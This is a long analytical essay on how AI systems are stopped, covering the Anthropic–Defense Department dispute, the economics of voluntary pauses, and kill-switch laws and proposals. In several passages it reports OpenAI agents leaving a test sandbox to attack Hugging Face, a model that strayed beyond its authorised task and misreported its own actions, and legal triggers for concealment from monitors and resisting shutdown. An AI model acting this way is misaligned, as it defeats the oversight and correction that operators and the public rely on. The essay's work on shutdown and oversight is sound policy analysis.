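US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 3 March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from the department's systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

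A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat operations. Michael cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the incident to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to it.

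In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not switch Claude off on the department's systems. Once it had delivered a model, it could not access or alter that copy, or see what the department asked it. A new version had to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers tested it first. The government's argument changed accordingly. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a second declaration a week later covered only the risk from new versions.

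What a developer can do therefore depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Can the developer halt it at once? | How can the developer change its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's public service, as with Fable 5 | Yes | By adding a safeguard or replacing the model |
| The Defense Department's systems, as with its version of Claude | No | By supplying a new version, which the department tests first |
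| A customer's own computers, using published weights | No | By publishing a new version, which the customer may decline to install |

New versions pose a serious risk. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued at a hearing in the California case that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to check as it would check hardware. A test can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model of its kind.

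### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic and set aside the designation under the first law. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as covering covert acts, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Lin also found that the department had not shown that it considered less intrusive measures, such as using its ordinary power to choose another supplier, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

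On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the 2018 law, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not on its motives. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.

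According to Lin's order, one such refusal came in 2025, when Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the department would need new versions of Claude, each shaped by Anthropic's training. It also accepted the department's decision to make a clean break rather than slowly investigate every use of Claude by its contractors.

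Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" has to mean something deceptive and subversive, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the department's terms or risk designation.

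The two rulings can coexist because they interpret different laws, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

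### What each side's argument means for a provider's stop

If the majority's reading stands, a supplier's ability and willingness to restrict its product can count against the supplier, however good its reasons. Henderson objected that a contractor willing and able to enforce its terms would automatically qualify as a risk. Suppliers that want defence work would then have a reason to give up their means of stopping a model, or at least to promise not to use them. Members of Congress have proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down dangerous systems, so a developer could be legally required to keep a capability that the Pentagon treats as a threat.

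The majority's reasoning also applies to model-level stops. When Claude refuses a task because of its training, the refusal still reflects an earlier decision by Anthropic. A customer who objects to the supplier's control may therefore also object to the model's self-restraint. An agent trained to refuse unsafe orders is useful to the public only if it sometimes refuses orders its operator wants carried out.

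Anthropic holds that a supplier may set limits openly and that a customer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the department could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good answer while the parties are negotiating a contract, but a weaker one once the customer depends on the product. The department's six-month transition suggests that replacing Claude was slow. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

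If Anthropic cannot reach Claude on the department's systems, as it says in its factual defence, it cannot stop Claude there even after discovering a dangerous fault. It can only warn the department and supply a better version. This protects the department from its supplier, but removes the supplier as a backup if the department's own staff fail to act.

A contract could reduce both risks by treating emergencies differently from disagreements. The invoice firm might let its model supplier cut off an agent that is attacking a bank, but require 30 days' notice before the supplier changes its terms. A military customer may want to keep even the emergency stop for itself, because a sudden halt during an operation could kill people. It would then need someone ready to use the stop at any hour.

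## Voluntary stops by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: what competition does to the decision

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models because the government ordered it to restrict them. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models without being ordered to, although their rivals could have taken advantage. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down alone.

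### Why neither firm stops first

Suppose two firms sell invoice agents, and both discover the same fault in their own. A firm that leaves its agents running expects to lose $8 million in mistaken payments that it will have to refund. Stopping them costs $6 million in lost revenue and repairs. If only one firm stops, some of its customers move to the other, which costs it a further $5 million and earns its rival the same amount. One firm's results, in millions of dollars, are:

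| | Rival stops | Rival keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | −6 | −6 − 5 = −11 |
| Firm keeps running | −8 + 5 = −3 | −8 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by running, whatever the other does. A firm that keeps running loses 3 instead of 6 if its rival stops, and 8 instead of 11 if its rival also runs. Both therefore keep running and lose 8 each, although they would have lost only 6 each if both had stopped.

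A halt imposed on both firms prevents either from taking the other's customers. Each firm loses 6 if both stop and 8 if both continue, so both should welcome the order, much as a trader can accept an exchange halt that binds all traders. A promise to stop together is weaker, because each firm would gain 3 by breaking it. An order that covers only one firm leaves that firm with the worst result, −11. The June directive came close to this, since it restricted Anthropic's models and left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the market.

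The conclusion depends on the size of the three costs. Let R be the expected loss from running, S the cost of stopping, and T the value of the customers who move. The firms face the dilemma only when

S < R < S + T

which here is 6 < 8 < 11. If the fault were bad enough to cost more than 11, each firm would stop without waiting for the other. If it cost less than 6, neither firm would gain even from a joint stop, though the agents might still be harming outsiders. Customer loyalty matters too: if the customers who moved were worth less than 2, each firm would stop alone.

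Another assumption of the game is that the firms face this choice only once. If such faults keep occurring, each firm can keep stopping as long as the other does, and go back to running if the other cheats. A firm that cheats gains 3 once and then loses 2 in every later round. Mutual restraint can therefore last if each firm values the next round at least 60% as much as the present one. Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing, which is difficult when the other has quietly left a fault in place.

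Even a firm that isn't greedy can reach the same result. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley imagined a company that believes AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company itself moves quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. That company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely, and its rivals may think the same about themselves.

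### What the two companies held back

| Announced in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some testing of an unreleased model, Astra | Large advances in coding and hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Monitoring, alignment and security had to keep up |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Fell short of its safety standard |
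| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, until at least January | A higher standard for security and alignment |

OpenAI's first restrictions came within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that attack and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

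OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. The rating means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company added safeguards and had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The restrictions gave OpenAI some weeks to prepare but did not prevent the release.

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October, but shelved the model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done. Both weaknesses would make an agent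 harder to stop in time, because an operator who relies on the agent's own reports may never learn of the behaviour that should prompt a stop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the November measures in an essay and said no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

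These were stops to development or release. Anthropic's existing models stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so customers' agents kept running. One OpenAI pause may be a partial exception. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (SnipVote, 2026), an AI-written summary of a Verge story, dates this to 20 September and adds that the models stopped using tools. If that is right, OpenAI halted some agents, though perhaps only its own.

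### How much the companies gave up

The game predicts that neither company would stop first, yet both stopped. The most likely reason is that they gave up less by stopping than they would have in the game, since nobody lost a service they were already using. The Hugging Face attack had also shown OpenAI how damaging it could be to continue.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage. But by September the company was short of computing power. Demand for Astra was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Slower training would have freed some capacity for paying customers.

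Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

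Both could be right, because a company can lose sales by launching six weeks late even if its research has barely slowed. But the estimate suggests that Anthropic gave up less of its long-term position than "six weeks" implies. The estimate is less useful for judging what the delay achieves, since Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment.

A shorter wait may matter more if it is repeated. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model from Lifland's group and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence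 by 37 days.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a voluntary stop delayed a company's work or fit its existing schedule. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators from METR and other organisations now work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, so they may be able to check.

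Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but they had been trading for less than two weeks, and there were rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

### What rewards a firm for stopping

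*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also reward caution. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about its appeal.

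In the game, a reward of this kind changes the result only if it is worth more than 3. If any firm that stops gains 4 in goodwill, a firm that stops alone loses 7 instead of 11, which is less than the 8 it would lose by running. If its rival also stops, it loses 2 by stopping and would lose 3 by running. Each firm therefore does better by stopping whatever its rival does, so both stop without an order.

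Liability makes running the agents more expensive. If the agents also harm outsiders and the law makes each firm pay more than 3 for that harm, both firms will stop. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but thinks safety also needs regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own".

Customers may also reward stopping, since some would leave a firm that knowingly runs a faulty agent. But they have to know about the fault, and stopping the agent may be what reveals it, while a firm that keeps running might repair the fault before anyone notices. Concern for reputation is therefore likely to encourage stopping most when the danger is already public. Unlike an operator who quietly halts an agent, Anthropic made its announcement amid public attention and heavy criticism. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*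 (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Both companies have taken competition into account in their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

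In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. According to *Time* magazine, the revised policy committed the company to delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

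Anthropic justified the 2024 clause by arguing that it would add little to a danger its rival had already created. The argument makes sense for a harm that one careless company is enough to cause. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions changes little. The argument fails for the faulty invoice agents because each firm's agents pay different forged invoices, so two firms with faulty agents do twice the damage.

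Such clauses could support mutual restraint if companies could check on one another, as in the repeated game. Without reliable information, two companies could loosen their safeguards because each suspects the other of doing so.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to stop

A company may generally hold back its own product, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Perez notes that the leaders of three rival companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, backed the essay on the day it appeared. At a recent staff meeting, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause that companies would take together.

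On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

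The subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Even if they show this, a safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Court rejected that defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said cheap engineering would endanger the public.

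Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can probably still warn one another about a fault, since the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Each company would then have to decide for itself whether to stop.

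A government order largely avoids the difficulty, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared rules in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new level of capability, though the proposal did not specify the exact threshold. If the government imposed such rules, a company that paused would know that its rivals faced the same test.

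### From delayed models to running agents

Perez points out that proposals to slow development leave open how to stop systems already in use. Operators of those systems probably face stronger competitive pressure than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Customers do not rely on an unreleased model, but if a start-up halts an invoicing agent that 500 firms use, those firms may start looking for another supplier the same day. The start-up may also have only minutes to decide, whereas a developer can consider a delay for weeks.

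But competition hardly matters when a running agent is losing money as fast as Knight's router did. It is more likely to change the decision when the damage is slow or uncertain, or falls on other people. A company may also decide against a stop without competitive pressure. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI let a test continue that served no customers.

Operators can copy the developers by setting the trigger for a stop before money is at stake. OpenAI defined its Critical level before it tested Astra, so its staff did not have to invent a standard with a launch approaching.

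An operator can also reduce what it loses by stopping. Each firm in the game could keep a simple program ready to pay regular suppliers while its agent is off. If this cut the loss of customers from 5 to 1, a firm would lose 7 by stopping alone and 8 by not stopping, so it would stop even if its rival kept running.

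## What the law requires and what the incident record shows

If a halt bound every competitor, no company would have to decide whether to stop before the others. But someone needs the legal power to order such a halt, and few laws grant it. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how the companies involved should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve, or when a system may restart.

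The United States has no general law on stopping AI. State AI laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and do not give anyone the authority to halt a running system. This helps explain why the government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping an AI system between the company that makes it and the organisation that uses it. Article 14(4)(e) requires makers of high-risk systems to let human overseers interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the Act's term for an operator, to suspend use of the system and inform the maker and the national regulator if the deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

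Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but the invoice agent probably would not, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list. The Act therefore does not require a stop button for many agents that can spend money or delete data.

Perez criticises such provisions for leaving questions open, including who may stop the system, what counts as a safe state and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Khan's tests of cancel functions show why this matters. A button that reported a run as cancelled while a payment still went through would not have brought the agent to a safe state, but a maker could install one and believe it had complied.

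The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A separate power already applies to general-purpose models, which most agents run on. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has let the European Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first, so the power is better suited to fixing a persistent fault than to stopping an agent that is deleting a database. It also gives the Commission no control over the cloud host or the bank.

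### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, would have imposed shutdown requirements on cloud hosts as well as developers. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy they controlled. If a customer bought enough computing power to train such a model, the company running the computing cluster would have had to be able to shut down the resources that customer was using to train or operate any model.

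This would have given a second company the means to halt a developer that refused to act. The bill gave no official the power to order the host to do so directly, though the attorney general could have sued for a court order. It would also have added little where a developer owned its own computers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

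### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 in Congress on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

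The bill covers a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would revise these definitions every year. A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing output;
2. end users' access to it;
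3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
4. shut the whole system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
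- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires damage, so the government could sometimes act before any occurs. But a jailbreak that has done no harm fits none of the four kinds, and the bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic.

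The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion either. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, since the bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill might also not apply because nearly all the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If the revenue and customer requirements apply to each model separately, a company's most capable unreleased system falls outside the bill.

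A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, by inspection if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

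The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. A company that received an order on a Friday and appealed on Sunday could wait until the following Friday for a reply. The bill sets no deadline for the court and gives customers no right to challenge the order. It does not say when an order expires or what the company must show before restarting.

The penalty for disobeying an order could be up to $20 million a day, while a company near the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, so it would lose more by withdrawing all its products than by paying the penalty. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry the larger company more than the penalty.

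Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill had not become law by November, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Feldgoise and colleagues list two other AI kill switch proposals in Congress, Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey.

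### Newsom's second attempt and Britain's refusal

Two years after his veto, Newsom issued an order on 18 September that Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described as reviving parts of the bill he had rejected. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told a state agency to advise by 16 November on whether the law should require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation checking regularly that it works. The order did not itself require anyone to build one. Newsom appointed four outside experts to help, including the former White House official Jason Goldman, who called "whether a model can be reliably shut down" one of the hardest questions (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

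The recommendations, published on 18 November, would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The company would still make the first decision, because the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

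California's legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law. Its members return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 to publish criteria for the independent organisations that might check a shutdown switch.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline quotes a warning about "the super intelligences created in the US", which suggests the objection that a British switch could not control American systems. This objection is fair for development, since Britain cannot easily stop a laboratory in California from training a model. It is weaker for agents already in use, because British law can bind a bank in London or a data centre in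 Manchester, and either could cut off an agent whose model runs abroad.

| Law or proposal | Who must be able to stop the system | Who could order a stop | Does it reach an ordinary cloud host? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Maker and deployer | Deployer or national regulator | No | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No specific duty | European Commission | No | Power in force since August 2026 |
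| SB 1047 | Developer and operators of large clusters | A court | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that offer AI systems | Secretary of Homeland Security | No | Not enacted |
| California's recommendations | Developers of large systems | State officials | Not specified | No law yet |

The emergency power that Perez proposes, to order halts at the infrastructure layer, would fill the gap in the fourth column.

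### What courts can already do

Cloud hosts and websites do not always need an order before cutting someone off, but their legal right to do so is less settled than their technical ability. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from older cases about automated programs that collect data from websites. In 2000, after eBay's technical blocks failed to keep out one such program, a court ordered the program's owner to stop. Three years later, California's supreme court narrowed the legal theory behind that order, holding that it did not cover electronic messages that neither damaged a computer system nor impaired its operation.

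LinkedIn had more trouble when it blocked a company called hiQ from collecting users' profiles. hiQ won a preliminary order against the block, which an appeals court upheld twice. LinkedIn eventually won based on the terms of its user agreement, more than five years after the dispute began. A bank that blocks the invoice firm's agent would be safer with a contract that allows the block.

Regulators and courts can also order a company to destroy a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' data. Deletion goes further than switching off a server because it is meant to eliminate the capability. But copying a model's weights is quick, and outsiders cannot readily tell whether a copy survives. The FTC relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied.

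### The case against a switch held by the state

A government could use a kill switch to punish a company it dislikes. This worry is realistic because a federal judge found in August 2026 that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the Secretary of Homeland Security consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but all three serve the same president. Some of the bill's triggers are also vague. For example, loss of control includes disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, which offers some protection, but a short expiry date and a prompt court hearing would offer more.

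Officials can also make honest mistakes, and the cost of a mistake depends on how much they switch off. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, H the harm that a stop would then prevent, and C the cost of the stop to users. The stop is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose an incident would do $500 million of damage. If withdrawing the model from everybody would cost its users $50 million, officials should be at least 10% sure that the alarm is genuine before doing so. If suspending one account would prevent the same damage and cost $50,000, a chance of one in 10,000 is enough. A broad stop therefore requires much stronger evidence, which a government far from the system is poorly placed to gather.

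Officials would have to get much of that evidence from the company they might shut down. The federal bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. California's recommendations would shorten the state's own limit from 15 days to 48 hours, but even the shorter limit would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until days after Hugging Face had locked them out. A company also has less reason to look closely at an ambiguous alert if reporting it could lead to a shutdown.

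Independent auditors could supply some of the missing information, but companies usually choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, Lost Coast Outpost reports. The state's experts suggest that officials could assign auditors instead.

These objections apply most strongly to a government that acts first and on its own judgement. They apply less to a reserve power to step in when a company knows about a dangerous system and refuses to stop it, because the evidence would be clearer and nobody else may have the authority to act.

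### Who stopped 1,213 harmful systems

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases, to find out how often anyone stops AI that is doing harm. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400. He settled disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

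In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, institutions did most of the stopping:

| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

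Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Agencies and courts were responsible for 99 of the 241 stops, mostly under laws that were not written for AI.

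The 80% figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is. The database records incidents and near misses, so a halt that prevents any harm is unlikely to appear in it. This affects model-level stops most, because nobody reports an incident when an agent declines to pay a forged invoice.

The rule for what counts as a stop is also hard to apply. Perez excludes a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete, so the study records no stop for a shopping mall that withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child. But it records a stop for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. The two models' answers about what stopped the system, if anything did, matched in about 80% of cases.

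### Missing authority, missing technology and unused stops

Perez asked whether a stop had been possible in each of the 972 incidents without one, and found none in which it was impossible even in principle. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

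His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after critics documented its errors and racial skew, although switching it off would have been technically simple. His example of missing technology is a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky.

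The pattern changes with the system's autonomy. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. Combining his figures gives this breakdown:

| What happened | Not agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
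| Authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 883 | 210 | 120 |

In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system lacked some element of a stop, the missing element was technology. This is the opposite of the overall result, and suggests that giving officials the authority to stop agents will achieve little unless companies also build the technology to do it.

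But in the largest group of unstopped agentic incidents, 47 in all, a stop was available and nobody used it. Knight's staff, and OpenAI's responders on 27 June, could also have halted their systems sooner than they did. Clear triggers, and rules about who must act on them, might have helped in these cases, while a new legal power or a new switch would not necessarily have done so.

Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

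These results provide little evidence about AI agents built on language models, because only six of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology for a stop were software agents. Of the others, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and one was another kind of system. A car that fails to detect a trailer needs better sensors, whereas an agent that deletes a database may need only a narrower credential or a delay before deletion. The version of the incident database used here also predates the Hugging Face intrusion.

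The line between missing technology and missing authority can be a matter of opinion. In the PocketOS case, the host delayed deletions that people ordered through its website, but not those that programs ordered directly. One coder might call this missing technology, because the second route had no delay, while another might call it missing authority, because no rule required the host to use the delay there. Perez has no measure of how often the two models agreed on this distinction. On the broader question of whether a stop was possible, available or used, they agreed in only about 60% of cases.

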